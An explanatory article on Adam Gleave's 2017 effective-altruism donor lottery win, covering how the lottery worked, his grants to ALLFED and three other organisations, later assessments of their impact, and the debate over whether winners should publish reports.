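# Adam Gleave's 2017 donor lottery win and his report on how he gave the money away

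## What is a donor lottery, and how did the 2017 one work?

A donor lottery lets people who give modest sums to charity exchange their gift for a chance to direct a much larger one. Donors put money into a common pot, and a random draw picks one of them, with odds in proportion to what each put in. The winner recommends where the whole pot goes, but no donor receives any of the money. Adam Gleave, then a doctoral student in artificial intelligence at the University of California, Berkeley, won such a draw in January 2018 and got to recommend where $100,000 should go. *2017 donor lottery report* (Gleave, 2018), published on 12 November 2018, explains his decision to other donors and to people considering working for one of the organisations he reviewed.

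The Centre for Effective Altruism ran the lottery. It is one of the main organisations in effective altruism (EA), a movement that tries to use evidence and reasoning to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Both the lottery's announcement and Gleave's report appeared on the EA Forum, the movement's public discussion site.

### Shulman's proposal

The researcher Carl Shulman worked out the idea in 2016. Shulman observed in *Creating donor advised fund lottery* (2016) that hardly anyone can justify spending 1,000 hours researching a $1,000 donation. Publishing the research makes it more valuable, but some of what a donor learns is hard to pass on. For example, a donor who has read enough of a charity evaluator's work to trust its judgement can't simply transfer that trust to someone else. Some opportunities, such as paying for a new post or starting a new organisation, also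 have a minimum size that puts them out of a small donor's reach, however good the research. If, for these reasons, a donor would do more than *n* times as much good with *n* times the money, that donor should want a lottery in which each dollar buys a 1/*n* chance of directing *n* dollars. The lottery has no expected advantage over giving directly if the good done grows only in proportion to the money, and is worse if it grows more slowly than that.

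A casino or a state lottery could supply the gamble, but the operator's profit and, more importantly, taxes take a large cut of the stake. Financial derivatives take too much work to set up to be worthwhile for a small donor. Shulman's solution was for donors to bet with one another. Suppose one donor plans to give $500,000 to a charity that can absorb large sums, like the Against Malaria Foundation, and another has $1,000 but thinks the best option needs at least $100,000. The small donor gives the $1,000 to the large donor's charity. In return, with probability 1/100, the large donor gives $100,000 to the small donor's choice. On average, each charity gets the same amount as it would have without the bet.

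Shulman suggested that, for wider use, a non-profit collect entries in a donor-advised fund, an account at a charity from which a donor can recommend grants later. At the end of the year, the non-profit would draw a winner using a trusted public source of random numbers and invite that person to name a recipient, possibly after a long delay for research.

### The first lottery, January 2017

Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, ran the first lottery with Shulman that winter. They had planned a $100,000 pot, with Christiano's donor-advised fund covering whatever the entrants did not contribute, and a 1% fee for carrying the risk. Eighteen people entered, contributing between $100 and $5,050 each, for a total of $45,650. *Donor lottery details* records that Christiano then cut the pot to that total. This guaranteed that one of the entrants would win and removed Christiano's risk, so the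 fee was dropped. A winner who wanted a larger pot could still take a double-or-nothing bet towards $100,000.

Christiano divided the whole numbers from 0 to 16^10 − 1, about 1.1 trillion in all, among the entrants in proportion to their gifts. The winning number came from a randomness beacon, a public stream of random numbers that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology publishes every minute. At noon Pacific time on 15 January 2017, the first ten base-16 digits of its output equaled 55,689,239,567 in decimal. Timothy Telleen-Lawton won because his $5,050 gift had been assigned the numbers from 0 to about 121.6 billion. Christiano had also published a cryptographic hash of the terms, a short code computed from the text, so that people could detect any changes made after the number was known.

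Christiano spent three to four hours organising all this. Telleen-Lawton took more than three years to allocate the whole pot, according to *Donor lottery debrief*. Telleen-Lawton first chose to give $21,000 to the Czech Association for Effective Altruism to pay one full-time employee for a year, after teaching at two workshops the association hosted in October 2017.

### The 2017 rules

Shulman and Christiano then asked the Centre for Effective Altruism to take over the lottery. *Announcing the 2017 donor lottery* (Deere, 2017) invited entries from 16 December 2017. The pot was $100,000 again, and this time it stayed at that size. Christiano was the guarantor, who takes any unsold chances so that the pot reaches its full size however much others give.

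People entered by donating on the Centre's website, EffectiveAltruism.org, in ordinary money or, after commenters asked for it, in cryptocurrency. An entrant's chance of winning was their donation divided by the size of the block, the fixed sum that one winner allocates. For example, a $2,000 entry in a $100,000 block had a 2% chance.

Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery*, a guide from the organisation that now runs the scheme, explains the tickets with an example dated December 2017. Alice enters $20,000, Bob $10,000 and Carol $30,000. Each ticket is an unbroken range of numbers. Alice has the first 20% of the full range, Bob the next 10%, Carol the next 30% and the guarantor the last 40%. The ten beacon digits in the example come to 12,850,560,206, a little over 1% of the way along the full range, so Alice wins. If the number had fallen in the guarantor's range, the guarantor would have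 decided where the money went.

Donations beyond $100,000 open a second block. In the discussion under Deere's announcement, the organisers gave the example of $150,000 in entries. The first $100,000 fills one block, which an entrant is certain to win, and the remaining $50,000 fills half of the next. There is a 50% chance that an entrant wins the second block, in which case the guarantor adds the missing $50,000. Otherwise the guarantor wins it and allocates the $50,000 that entrants paid in. The guarantor breaks even on average and never has to contribute more than the value of one block, however many people enter.

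All blocks share one winning number. If Dave joins Alice, Bob and Carol with $50,000, his range covers the last 40% of the first block and the first 10% of the second. The same number can't fall in both parts of his range, so he has a 50% chance of winning one block and no chance of winning both.

Using the beacon meant the Centre did not control the draw. Ordinary lotteries usually publish winners' names so that outsiders can notice if the organiser's relatives keep winning. Here every participant could check the number directly, and the rules let a winner stay anonymous. A year later, a US government shutdown took the beacon offline, and the Centre switched to a public list of earthquakes, as the Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing an updated drawing protocol for the EffectiveAltruism.org donor lotteries* (2019) explains.

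Formally, the winner could only recommend a grant, but the Centre made the grant and had the final say. Deere told commenters that the Centre would do its best to follow the winner's choice unless it had a good reason not to, even if the recipient fell outside what people usually consider effective altruism. Deere's reason was that donors who feared a veto might not enter. The winner therefore relied more on the Centre's reputation than on any right to decide where the money went. The Centre encouraged winners to publish their reasoning but did not require it.

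### What an entrant gains

A donor who puts $5,000 into a $100,000 block gets a 5% chance of directing $100,000. Since 5% of $100,000 is $5,000, in expectation the lottery moves as much money to the donor's preferred charities as giving the $5,000 directly would.

Entering the lottery reduces the time a donor can expect to spend on research. Suppose that choosing well takes 45 hours, the time Gleave's own research took. A direct donor spends those 45 hours deciding where to give $5,000. A lottery entrant with a 5% chance of winning does the research only after a win, so the expected time is 2.25 hours. The winner's research directs $100,000, or roughly $2,200 per hour, compared with $111 per hour for the direct donor. The winner can also approach organisations that need more than $5,000 to do anything new. But a winner who gives the money to the charity that would have received the $5,000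 anyway has gained nothing, except perhaps if that charity had a use for one large sum that it did not have for a small one.

A donor's chance of winning is their stake divided by the size of the block, so it doesn't depend on who else enters. Shulman called it a common misconception that donors should worry about other entrants funding something useless. If someone with terrible plans enters, they take numbers that would otherwise have belonged to the guarantor, or they spill into another block. A donor who puts in $5,000 still has a 5% chance at $100,000. Hoping that someone wiser will win is therefore a poor reason to enter. One commenter advised people with that hope either to arrange beforehand that, if they won, the wiser person would make the recommendation, or to keep their money until after the draw and follow the winner's lead.

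The organisers acknowledged an exception for causes with very few supporters. Suppose a cause's supporters give $20,000 a year in total. If they all enter the same $100,000 block, the cause has a 20% chance of getting $100,000 and otherwise gets nothing. The average is still $20,000, but the first $20,000 may pay for something vital and the last $20,000 for something marginal, and better research after a win might not make up the difference. A donor to such a cause therefore has reason to care whether the others have entered. For causes with many donors, one $100,000 block hardly changes the total.

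### Why the organisers capped the pot

One commenter asked why the Centre used blocks rather than a single pot, topped up to $100,000 if necessary but with no upper limit. A single pot would expose the guarantor to less risk and let entrants with small stakes try for a much larger sum. The organisers replied that a surge of interest could then make the pot inefficiently large, and entrants wouldn't know its size until after they had paid. Winners who find $100,000 too small can arrange a further gamble, but they can't shrink a pot that is too large.

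"Inefficiently large" refers to diminishing returns. The best uses of money in a field run out, so the second $100,000 usually does less good than the first. The organisers gave the extreme example of Good Ventures, a large foundation, staking its entire endowment on a one-in-five chance of five times as much. The expected amount of money is unchanged, but a charitable dollar would do far more good if the foundation lost than if it won, so the bet destroys value. If the foundation staked only 1% of its endowment, the loss of value would be almost imperceptible.

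The organisers put a rough formula on this. The cost of the risk is about the curvature of the returns (how quickly they diminish) times the variance of the sum directed, and on that basis they said a $200,000 lottery costs about four times as much in risk as a $100,000 one. Whether the factor is really four depends on what else stays the same. A donor who stakes *c* in a block of size *B* directs *B* with probability *c*/*B* and otherwise nothing, and the variance of that is

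*c*(*B* − *c*).

If the chance of winning stays fixed, the stake must grow in proportion to the block, and the variance grows with the square of *B*. A $5,000 stake in a $100,000 block and a $10,000 stake in a $200,000 block both have a 5% chance of winning, but the second has four times the variance. However, a small donor does not usually have twice as much to give when the pot doubles. With the stake held at $5,000, moving from a $100,000 block to a $200,000 one multiplies the variance by about 2.05, so the growth is close to linear. The variance of the guarantor's giving does quadruple if the lottery doubles in size and entrants buy the same fraction of it.

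For the typical entrant, the argument for stopping at $100,000 is weaker than the fourfold figure suggests, though it still favours that limit. The organisers also had a more practical reason for choosing it. $100,000 was small compared with total giving in the movement and in most of its causes, but large enough to justify serious research. They were open to variations, though they kept the 2017 lottery simple. One suggestion in the discussion was to let a donor who wanted a bigger gamble hold the same range of numbers in several blocks at once, so that $30,000 would buy a 10% chance at $300,000 instead of a 30% chance at $100,000.

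### Gleave's entry and the draw

Entries closed on 10 January 2018, according to that month's EA Newsletter. Giving What We Can's *Donor Lottery* page dates the draw to 31 January 2018.

Gleave's stake was almost certainly $22,256.42. *Playing around with sci-kit learn on donations data* (riceissa, 2018), posted in July 2018, includes a table of donations that lists this amount beside Gleave's name under "Donor lottery". The table gives no dates and does not distinguish between lotteries, but only two had taken place by then, and Gleave was not among the eighteen entrants to the first. In a $100,000 block, that stake gave him a 22.3% chance of winning.

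The total from entrants is less certain. The table also lists $65,924 from a "Benefactor", evidently the guarantor's share. If that filled the rest of a second block, entrants contributed $134,076. The individual entries, excluding those from the first lottery, add up to about $136,000, roughly $2,000 more than that, possibly because the table lists one entry twice. Either way, entrants filled about a third of the second block. The Centre for Effective Altruism's *Announcing the 2019-20 Donor Lottery* (2019) names only Gleave as the winner of the 2017–18 lottery, so the other block presumably went to the guarantor.

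Gleave therefore did not quite fit Shulman's argument about small donors. Winning multiplied Gleave's original gift by about 4.5, compared with 20 for a $5,000 entrant. Spending 45 hours on research after a win meant about ten hours in expectation for Gleave, compared with 2.25 for the smaller entrant. Even without a lottery, someone with $22,000 to give has fair reason to spend a few days deciding where to give it.

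## How did Gleave choose, and who received the money?

Gleave directed $70,000, most of the pot, to the Alliance to Feed the Earth in Disasters (ALLFED), which works out how to feed people after a catastrophe has ruined ordinary farming. The rest, at most $30,000, was shared by three other organisations: the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI), a think tank that studies threats to civilisation; AI Impacts, which tries to forecast when advanced AI will arrive and what it will change; and Wild-Animal Suffering Research, which studied the welfare of animals in nature.

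The split is surprising because Gleave was a doctoral student in AI. Of the four recipients, only AI Impacts works on AI alone, while GCRI treats AI as one danger among several. These two shared $30,000 with Wild-Animal Suffering Research, so together they received less than 30% of the pot.

### The research

Gleave wrote mainly for other donors, because several of the organisations he chose still lacked large sums that they could use well. According to *Should donor lottery winners write reports*, sharing his evaluation was his main reason for publishing. The report therefore covers his philosophical starting points and his search for candidates as well as his conclusions, and it lists the measures he planned to use to judge the grants later.

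The starting points matter because the four recipients have different aims. A donor who cares mostly about the long-term future can rank ALLFED, GCRI and AI Impacts, but comparing any of them with Wild-Animal Suffering Research also requires a view on how much the suffering of wild animals counts. A reader who disagrees with Gleave about that can still use the facts about each organisation and ignore the ranking. Naming the measures in advance also makes it harder for a donor to redefine success after seeing the results.

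Even if Gleave had spent all 45 hours of research on the four recipients, he would have had about eleven hours for each. That is enough time for a careful person to read an organisation's main papers and question its staff, but probably not to rebuild its cost-effectiveness estimates. The case for funding ALLFED depends especially heavily on those estimates.

### ALLFED in 2018

ALLFED's main concern was a catastrophe that dims or blocks the sun. A large nuclear war could do this by filling the upper atmosphere with smoke, and harvests would then fail across the world. ALLFED proposed "alternate foods", which people could make from biomass or fossil fuels without needing sunlight during the catastrophe. Examples include protein extracted from leaves, sugar from crop stalks, mushrooms, and single-celled organisms grown on natural gas, which producers already sell as fish feed. ALLFED calculated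 that it was technically possible to feed everyone at least twice over with such methods.

The argument for funding work on alternate foods was that only ALLFED seemed to be doing it. ALLFED held that others had already put so much effort into storing food and preventing war that further effort there would achieve less. It also argued that the benefits would reach far beyond the people saved from starvation, because civilisation might collapse after a global famine and never recover. Even if it recovered, the survivors might be more prone to totalitarianism, or might build advanced AI with worse values.

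ALLFED was very small. It had introduced itself on the EA Forum in 2017 and hired its first full-time employee, Finan Adamson, in 2018. Adamson had already volunteered there for a year on a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism. Several other volunteers could have done more if ALLFED had been able to pay them. David Denkenberger, its director, had given it half his income for three years running.

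ALLFED produced a lot for its size. Journals accepted five of its papers in about a year. One estimated what alternate foods would cost and how many more lives they could save than stored food, and another examined whether people living on them would get enough vitamins and minerals. A third argued that no country should keep more than 100 nuclear weapons, because using more would do unacceptable damage to the attacker's own food supply even if nobody fired back. ALLFED also gave a dozen talks, ran a catastrophe planning exercise in London and spent three months in India and Sri Lanka looking for research partners.

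The other two papers touched on AI. One classified the ways AI could cause a global catastrophe, including by cutting off the electricity needed by the industry that modern farming depends on. The other proposed a colour scale for communicating global risks, which put AI alignment at red and nuclear war one step lower, at orange. ALLFED also co-wrote a survey of proposed solutions to AI safety, which won a prize in a competition run by the company GoodAI. But none of the projects it sought money for in 2019 was about AI, so it's fair to treat the $70,000 as a grant for food security.

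### What more money would buy

By November 2018, with Gleave's grant awarded, ALLFED had enough money to keep operating at its existing level through 2019, but it wanted to grow much faster. It had detailed plans for spending $1.5 million, including commitments from people who would join if the money came. It estimated its remaining funding gap at $0.5 million to $1.5 million, or roughly 7 to 21 times Gleave's grant, depending on applications pending with other funders.

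ALLFED set out what it could do at different levels of funding, with several alternatives at most levels:

| Further funding | One of the projects it would pay for |
|---|---|
| $20,000 | Videos showing households how to make foods such as wheat-leaf protein |
| $50,000 | An estimate of how fast, and at what cost, existing chemical plants could switch to making food |
| $100,000 | A growth chamber that simulates the tropics during a nuclear winter, to test whether crops could move there |
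| $300,000 | A country-by-country map of the biomass and industry available for alternate foods |
| $1 million | Experiments on turning factories that make ethanol from crop waste over to human food |

The list supports Shulman's point about minimum sizes. A donor with $5,000 could not fully fund even the cheapest project, while $70,000 would cover one project from each of the first two rows.

### How good was the case for ALLFED?

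Denkenberger estimated that alternate foods could save lives in the present generation for between $0.20 and $400 each, in expectation. Even the top of that range is well below the few thousand dollars that the best global health charities need to save a life. By his estimate, $70,000 would save between 175 and 350,000 lives in expectation. Denkenberger had also argued that $100 million spent on alternate foods would probably do more good for the far future, per dollar, than spending on AI safety.

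ALLFED also estimated that reaching full preparedness one day sooner would save between 100 and 40,000 expected lives. Preparation only helps if it comes before the catastrophe, so the gain from one extra day of being prepared is the chance that disaster strikes that day, multiplied by the number of people preparation would save. Over a year, the range is 36,500 to 14.6 million lives. If preparation would save a billion people, for example, the low figure implies a yearly chance of catastrophe of about 1 in 27,000, and the high figure about 1 in 70. The range could therefore fit both the view that such a disaster is very remote and the view that one is likely within a lifetime.

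The main difficulty is that these figures describe full preparedness, and $70,000 is less than a thousandth of the $100 million in Denkenberger's comparison. The width of the range matters less, since a donor might reasonably accept a gamble whose worst estimate still looks good. To value Gleave's grant, one would need to know how many days sooner it would bring full preparedness, which the estimate for speed doesn't give. The early money could be worth much more than the average dollar if it turned an obscure idea into a field that governments and foundations later funded, or almost nothing if nobody read the papers before the disaster.

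So a lot depended on whether ALLFED could get anyone in power to act. One commenter on the EA Forum said the path to policymakers had always been their biggest question about the organisation, and was pleasantly surprised to learn that ALLFED had presented its work at a study for DARPA, the US military's research agency. But a talk is only a first step, and ALLFED's attempt to raise money outside effective altruism had gone badly. The fundraiser it hired left after a month, partly because remote work didn't suit them and partly because it was hard to interest mainstream funders in existential risk. Officials may well be easier to persuade than foundations, since feeding the population in an emergency is already their job, but ALLFED had yet to show this.

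ALLFED's youth may have made it a better fit for a lottery winner than for other funders. *2018-19 Donor Lottery Report, pt. 1*, by a later winner, suggests that people who give between $100,000 and $1 million a year are well placed, among other things, to look closely at very young organisations and support their early operations. Its example is Gleave's grant to ALLFED. For a group with one full-time employee, $70,000 makes a real difference to what it can attempt. This also helps make sense of giving so much to one recipient. Donors usually spread their money when each recipient would soon run out of good uses for it, and ALLFED, if its plans were realistic, was far from that point.

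### Wild-Animal Suffering Research

Wild-Animal Suffering Research, by contrast, already had a much larger backer. The Animal Welfare Fund pools donations for its manager, Lewis Bollard, to distribute. Bollard also worked at the Open Philanthropy Project, a large grantmaker. The fund had given $30,000 for research on wild-animal suffering in April 2017, through the Effective Altruism Foundation. It gave another $50,000 through the foundation that November, and $100,000 in March 2018, while Gleave was still deciding.

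Bollard explained the November grant in EA Funds' *November 2017* (2017). The fund's benchmark was the top charities recommended by Animal Charity Evaluators, which compares animal charities. To beat it, Bollard looked for groups that were at least as promising and could use more additional money than those charities, but not so much that Open Philanthropy would already have put time into making them a large grant. Such groups would typically be small, esoteric or high-risk.

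Those criteria would suit a lottery winner about as well as they suited the fund, which limits what a second donor could add. The March grant alone was as large as the entire lottery pot. Even if Gleave had given Wild-Animal Suffering Research all the money that did not go to ALLFED, it would have received a sixth of what the fund had provided in under a year. A gift of that size could still pay for a piece of research or make the group a little less dependent on one manager's judgement, but the organisation's survival was unlikely to depend on it.

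## What did the grants and the report achieve?

Gleave's report was among the first ten posts to win an EA Forum Prize. Nuño Sempere, who worked with the Quantified Uncertainty Research Institute, estimated the value of all ten posts and the projects behind them in *Relative Impact of the First 10 EA Forum Prize Winners* (NunoSempere, 2021). This appears to be the only numerical assessment of what the lottery win achieved. The estimates took 10 to 30 hours in total, and Sempere warned readers not to take the results too seriously.

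### An estimate in research papers

Sempere's unit was the quality-adjusted research paper. A fairly valuable paper counts as 0.1 and a particularly valuable one as 1. The scale runs from about 0.0001 for a thoughtful comment to 1,000 or more for Claude Shannon's founding paper on information theory. It does not adjust for differences in value between fields, so a fairly valuable paper on food security scores the same as one on AI alignment, although Sempere acknowledged that one might turn out to be worth 20 times the other.

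| What Sempere valued | 80% interval, in quality-adjusted papers |
|---|---|
| The grants | 0.5 to 4 |
| Gleave winning rather than another entrant | −0.05 to 0.5 |
| The write-up alone | 0.05 to 0.25 |

To estimate what the grants achieved, Sempere imagined the money paying new researchers at the four organisations. At an assumed salary of $20,000 to $40,000 a year, $100,000 pays for 30 to 60 months of work. Sempere assumed that each new hire would produce the equivalent of 0.01 to 0.05 papers a month, or 0.3 to 3 papers in total. The grantees did the work, so the funders get only part of the credit. Sempere put their share at 30% to 50%, which lowers the range to roughly 0.09 to 1.5 papers.

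The published range is well above this. Sempere also counted "status effects", mainly a boost to ALLFED's reputation, and a commenter, Misha Yagudin, noticed that the model did not reduce these by the same share. Reputation therefore probably accounts for a large part of the estimate, and it is the part with the least evidence.

Sempere also guessed the output per hire, by imagining an ALLFED employee's month and asking how surprising it would be if the person produced less than 0.01 or more than 0.05. For AI safety organisations, Sempere worked from 12 actual papers produced on a budget of $3 million, and got only 0.002 to 0.015 per person per month. That rate would cut the research part of the lottery estimate to between a fifth and a third. Sempere thought ALLFED might have been about five times as productive per hire because it was just starting to grow, but the gap could equally be an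 error. When the commenter MichaelA asked, Sempere conceded that the guess left out the skills new staff build up and what they learn from dead ends, which would raise the estimate.

The other two intervals were not based on a model. Sempere recognised some of the other entrants as intelligent and savvy, and would have paid "not much" to have Gleave win again. He valued Gleave's win somewhat more after learning that Gleave later joined the Long-Term Future Fund. Sempere credited the write-up with establishing the custom of lottery reports and helping ALLFED's standing, but expected most of its effect to come after 2021.

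### What would have happened otherwise?

Yagudin objected that the entrants would have given the $100,000 away anyway. To find out what the lottery added, one would have to estimate how much good an average $100,000 from such donors does, perhaps by surveying them, and subtract that. Sempere replied that sharing out the credit already accounted for this.

It doesn't. Sempere was using the Shapley value, which credits each participant with the average of what they add over all the orders in which the participants could join. Take two participants, funders who can only research their giving shallowly and an evaluator who can research it well but has no money. The evaluator's share is

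½ × (value of well-researched giving − value of ordinary giving).

Yagudin pointed out that if ordinary giving does 80% as much good as well-researched giving, the evaluator deserves 10% of the total, and that a share of 30% to 50% is right only if ordinary giving does at most 40% as much good. Sempere at first denied that this followed, but eventually agreed that it would make more sense to judge the evaluation step by itself.

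The range of 0.5 to 4 papers is therefore best read as a guess at what the money bought. The comparison between Gleave and another entrant comes closer to counterfactual impact (the difference an action made compared with what would have happened without it), and its range includes zero. But it compares one lottery winner with another, so it doesn't show how much better either would have done than a few dozen donors each choosing alone.

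Sempere had found it hard to see how publishing the write-up could have done harm, but MichaelA objected that people who gave to ALLFED, volunteered there or took a job there because of it might otherwise have done something better. ALLFED's bold numerical claims might also put some people off the wider field. MichaelA raised these concerns even though ALLFED was one of the three places MichaelA had given the most to. MichaelA thought that an 80% interval for the write-up's total effect would probably stay above zero, but that a 95% interval would not. Sempere agreed, and in May 2021 listed the point as one of three mistakes that commenters had found in the ten evaluations, calling that error rate "quite brutal".

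### Later funding

The Survival and Flourishing Fund advises a few wealthy donors, mainly Skype co-founder Jaan Tallinn, on which grants to make. It has published its recommendations since 2019, and they include three of Gleave's four recipients. The amounts below are in thousands of dollars and exclude pledges to match other donors' gifts.

| Year | ALLFED | GCRI | AI Impacts |
|---|---|---|---|
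| 2019 | 10 | 90 | 70 |
| 2020 | – | 349 | 60 |
| 2021 | 1,154 | 48 | 303 |
| 2022 | 427 | 15 | 546 |
| 2023 | 1,159 | – | 341 |
| 2024 | 113 | 53 | – |
| 2025 | 30 | – | – |
| 2026 | 581 | – | 351 |
| Total | 3,474 | 555 | 1,671 |

Gleave's $70,000 grant to ALLFED is about 2% of what the fund went on to recommend for it. The timing gives little evidence that his early grant drew in the later ones. In 2019, the year after Gleave's report, the fund recommended nine times as much for GCRI as for ALLFED, close to the reverse of Gleave's preference, and in 2020 it recommended nothing for ALLFED. If the report did raise ALLFED's standing, the fund took more than two years to act on it.

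More plausibly, the $70,000 may have helped ALLFED's very small team keep publishing until larger funders had a body of work to judge. But ALLFED also had a grant from the Centre for Effective Altruism, half of Denkenberger's income and several other donors, so it might well have lasted until 2021 anyway, though with less published work.

### ALLFED's growth and its 2025 cuts

ALLFED released 16 research papers in 2025, according to *Support ALLFED at a critical juncture for global food resilience* (JuanGarcia, 2025). Journals accepted five of its papers in the year before Gleave's report. ALLFED also cites a review of research on global catastrophic risk that counts four people associated with ALLFED among the field's ten most prolific authors. ALLFED's own staff contributed to that review.

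ALLFED has also made some progress with officials. Whether it could do so was the main doubt about it in 2018. By its own account, it has helped the governments of the United Kingdom and Argentina, among others, prepare for catastrophic food shocks. In November 2025, however, it still described the policy and economic side of its plans as undeveloped. One experiment had also made no headway since 2018, and in 2025 ALLFED was still asking for $100,000 for the growth chamber on its 2018 list. It had meanwhile simulated moving cold-tolerant crops to new regions, and found that this could roughly double food production in the worst years.

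By then ALLFED was shrinking. The Survival and Flourishing Fund had supplied most of its income for years, but at the end of 2024 ALLFED learned that the fund was turning towards AI safety and would give far less. *ALLFED emergency appeal* (Denkenberger, 2025) asked for $800,000 to avoid cutting the budget in half. The appeal fell short, and ALLFED halved its budget and reduced its team in June 2025. When a commenter asked why Open Philanthropy was not helping, Denkenberger answered that it had never given ALLFED a grant and had recently concluded that ALLFED was not a fit.

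Funding partly recovered in the 2026 round. The fund recommended $581,000, of which $562,000 was to come from Dustin Moskovitz, the Facebook co-founder whose fortune also pays for most of Open Philanthropy's grants. Tallinn was to give $19,000, and pledged up to $92,000 more if ALLFED raised money elsewhere. Both the decline and the recovery followed the priorities of a couple of very large donors, and a $70,000 gift in 2018 could hardly have affected either.

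### Was the case for ALLFED right?

ALLFED has revised one of the numbers its case depended on. Critics complained that it had averaged a range of estimates of the yearly chance of nuclear war and then applied that average year after year. In an invented example, the true chance is equally likely to be 0.1% or 2% a year, so the average is 1.05%. But 50 years without a war are much less likely if the chance is 2%, so after such a period the average should fall to about 0.63%. Leaving out this adjustment overstates the chance of war and therefore the value of preparing for it.

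ALLFED denied making a mistake. Its figure came from a study that estimated the chance of each step towards an accidental nuclear war. The study had already allowed for the steps that had never occurred, so a further reduction would count the same evidence twice. ALLFED lowered the probability anyway to reflect the peaceful years since the study's data ended, but added nothing for deliberate war or a war involving China. It said food research was still highly competitive with AI safety under the revised model. *Long Term Cost-effectiveness of Resilient Foods for Global Catastrophes* (Denkenberger, Sandberg and colleagues, 2022) reported at least 84% confidence that resilient foods were the better investment for the long term.

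People outside ALLFED have reached different conclusions, several of which JuanGarcia collects. The research group CEARCH estimated that campaigning for government policies against nuclear and volcanic winters would be around 30 times as cost-effective as a typical charity recommended by GiveWell, which looks for the best ways to save lives in poor countries. Vasco Grilo guessed that the cost-effectiveness of this kind of work was within the same order of magnitude as that of GiveWell's top charities. Marie Buhl of Rethink Priorities modelled a project meant to show that food production could grow quickly in a nuclear winter. Her central estimate was that it would cost $260 million to reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe by 0.01 percentage points, with a range of $2.2 million to $2.7 billion. Sempere strongly disagreed with ALLFED's own figures but thought the case for having an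 organisation in the area was relatively solid.

If GiveWell's charities save a life for a few thousand dollars, CEARCH's estimate implies a cost of one or two hundred dollars per life, within the range of $0.20 to $400 that Denkenberger gave in 2018. Grilo's estimate implies more than $400. Gleave's choice of field therefore still looks reasonable on most of these estimates, though less cost-effective than the most optimistic ones suggested. None of them measures the value of a $70,000 grant made when ALLFED had one full-time employee.

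### The other three recipients

Wild-Animal Suffering Research stopped being a separate organisation ten weeks after Gleave's report. Wild Animal Initiative (2019) announced on 21 January that the group was merging with Utility Farm, another small organisation with similar aims, because their work overlapped. The history in Wild Animal Initiative's *Transparency* makes the merger sound less equal. Utility Farm took over the other group's funds and changed its own name, while the remaining staff of Wild-Animal Suffering Research left for other reasons. The new organisation then changed direction to concentrate on supporting academic research.

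Wild Animal Initiative has done well since. Open Philanthropy awarded it $3.5 million in 2021. Animal Charity Evaluators' *Wild Animal Initiative* reports that the charity had revenue of $3.8 million in 2024 and has given $4.7 million to 72 research projects since 2023. Animal Charity Evaluators recommended it every year from 2021 to 2025, but could not reliably estimate how much suffering it averts per dollar. Little of this can be due to Gleave. Any grant money left at the merger passed to the new organisation, but the staff he had assessed did not move to it and their plans were not carried over.

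The Global Catastrophic Risk Institute (GCRI) and AI Impacts have had less eventful histories, and both have lasted. GCRI dates from 2011, so it was well established before the lottery, and its co-founder, Baum, was still its executive director in July 2026 (Baum 2026). The Survival and Flourishing Fund's support for GCRI peaked in 2020, and its most recent support was in 2024. AI Impacts, which receives its grants through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, went two years without a recommendation from the fund and then got $351,000 in 2026. Gleave divided at most $30,000 among three recipients, so his grant to either organisation could have paid for only a few months of one researcher's time.

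### The missing follow-up, and Gleave's later career

The measures listed in Gleave's 2018 report were part of the reason it won its prize. He could have used them in a second report to compare the grants' results with expectations, but he appears never to have published one.

Timothy Telleen-Lawton, who won the first lottery, did review the results of his grant. *Donor lottery debrief* names leaders of the Czech association who took part in a rationality organisation's programme for training instructors, and he thinks the movement is stronger for having them. This is his opinion of his own grant, so it can't settle what the money caused, but it does show which outcomes he thought worth counting. For Gleave's grants, outsiders have to infer even that from the recipients' later records.

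Gleave moved further into grantmaking and AI safety, joining the Long-Term Future Fund and then co-founding FAR.AI, an AI safety research organisation originally called the Fund for Alignment Research. The Survival and Flourishing Fund recommended about $5.4 million for FAR.AI between 2022 and 2026, nearly as much as it has recommended for ALLFED, GCRI and AI Impacts combined since 2019.

Yagudin suggested counting Gleave's move to the Long-Term Future Fund as a side effect of the lottery. A detailed public account of how someone chose four grants would be useful to a fund looking for a new manager. But Sempere and MichaelA took the appointment as a sign that Gleave already had good judgement. If they were right, the fund might have wanted Gleave even if someone else had won the lottery.

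## Are donor lotteries and winners' reports worthwhile?

Gleave did not have to publish anything. When the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA) announced the 2017 lottery, a reader noted that Telleen-Lawton had written several paragraphs about his choice the year before, and asked whether a future winner who simply wanted to give to a well-regarded cause would have to write anything. Deere answered that CEA would "strongly encourage" winners to publish useful research but would not require it. Another commenter objected that strong encouragement could itself deter people from entering, and suggested telling winners that they were welcome to share but had no social obligation to. Deere agreed and edited the answer, explaining that even the recipient's name and a couple of sentences would have been enough.

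One commenter still wanted winners to share something, and proposed that CEA publish their reasoning anonymously. Another doubted that the information would be worth much. The first replied that winning might lead someone to research a new or speculative cause they would otherwise have passed over, and that people could learn a lot from this.

### The Forum prize

Gleave's report won third prize, worth $250, in the EA Forum Prize for November 2018, after a runoff between three tied posts. First prize ($999) went to an account of one organisation's hiring round, and second prize ($500) went to a critique of the climate charity Cool Earth. The judges were the forum's four moderators and the three users with the most karma, a measure of readers' votes.

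CEA praised Gleave for using his brief access to an organisation's resources to collect and share information. It also liked that he explained his philosophical background and how he searched, which showed readers the limits of his analysis, and that he named measures for a later follow-up. Forum readers approved too, giving his post the most karma of the 30 on the forum's *Donor lotteries* reference page.

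The prize was in some tension with Deere's assurance to entrants a year earlier that they would owe nobody an explanation. CEA was now rewarding an explanation that takes a quarter of an hour to read, and the prize's stated purpose was to hold up good posts as examples. Aaron Gertler, the contact for the prize, wrote under Gleave's report that he hoped to see others like it from all future winners.

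### Do reports do more good than harm?

In December 2018 a forum user called rk, who was about to enter that winter's lottery, admitted that they didn't relish having to follow Gleave's example. If others felt the same, the reports might discourage people from entering. This would do real damage if lotteries are the best option for small donors, as rk thought they might be.

rk built a rough model to weigh two benefits of winners' reports against one drawback. A winner who expects to publish may choose more carefully, and other small donors may give better after reading the report. The drawback is that some people stay out of the lottery and give less effectively on their own. In the model, the benefits were about 300 times as large as the drawback, and rk concluded that willing winners should probably write reports.

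Most of that factor comes from the assumed size of the group of donors who might learn from a report, which rk called a very rough estimate. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose reports deter a tenth of the entrants to a $100,000 lottery, each of whom would have done 10% more good through the lottery. The loss is equivalent to $1,000 in donations. Now suppose that small donors give $30 million a year in total, and that a report makes their giving 1% better. The gain is equivalent to $300,000. Both effects are 1% changes, so the gain is 300 times the loss only because the donor pool is 300 times the size of the pot.

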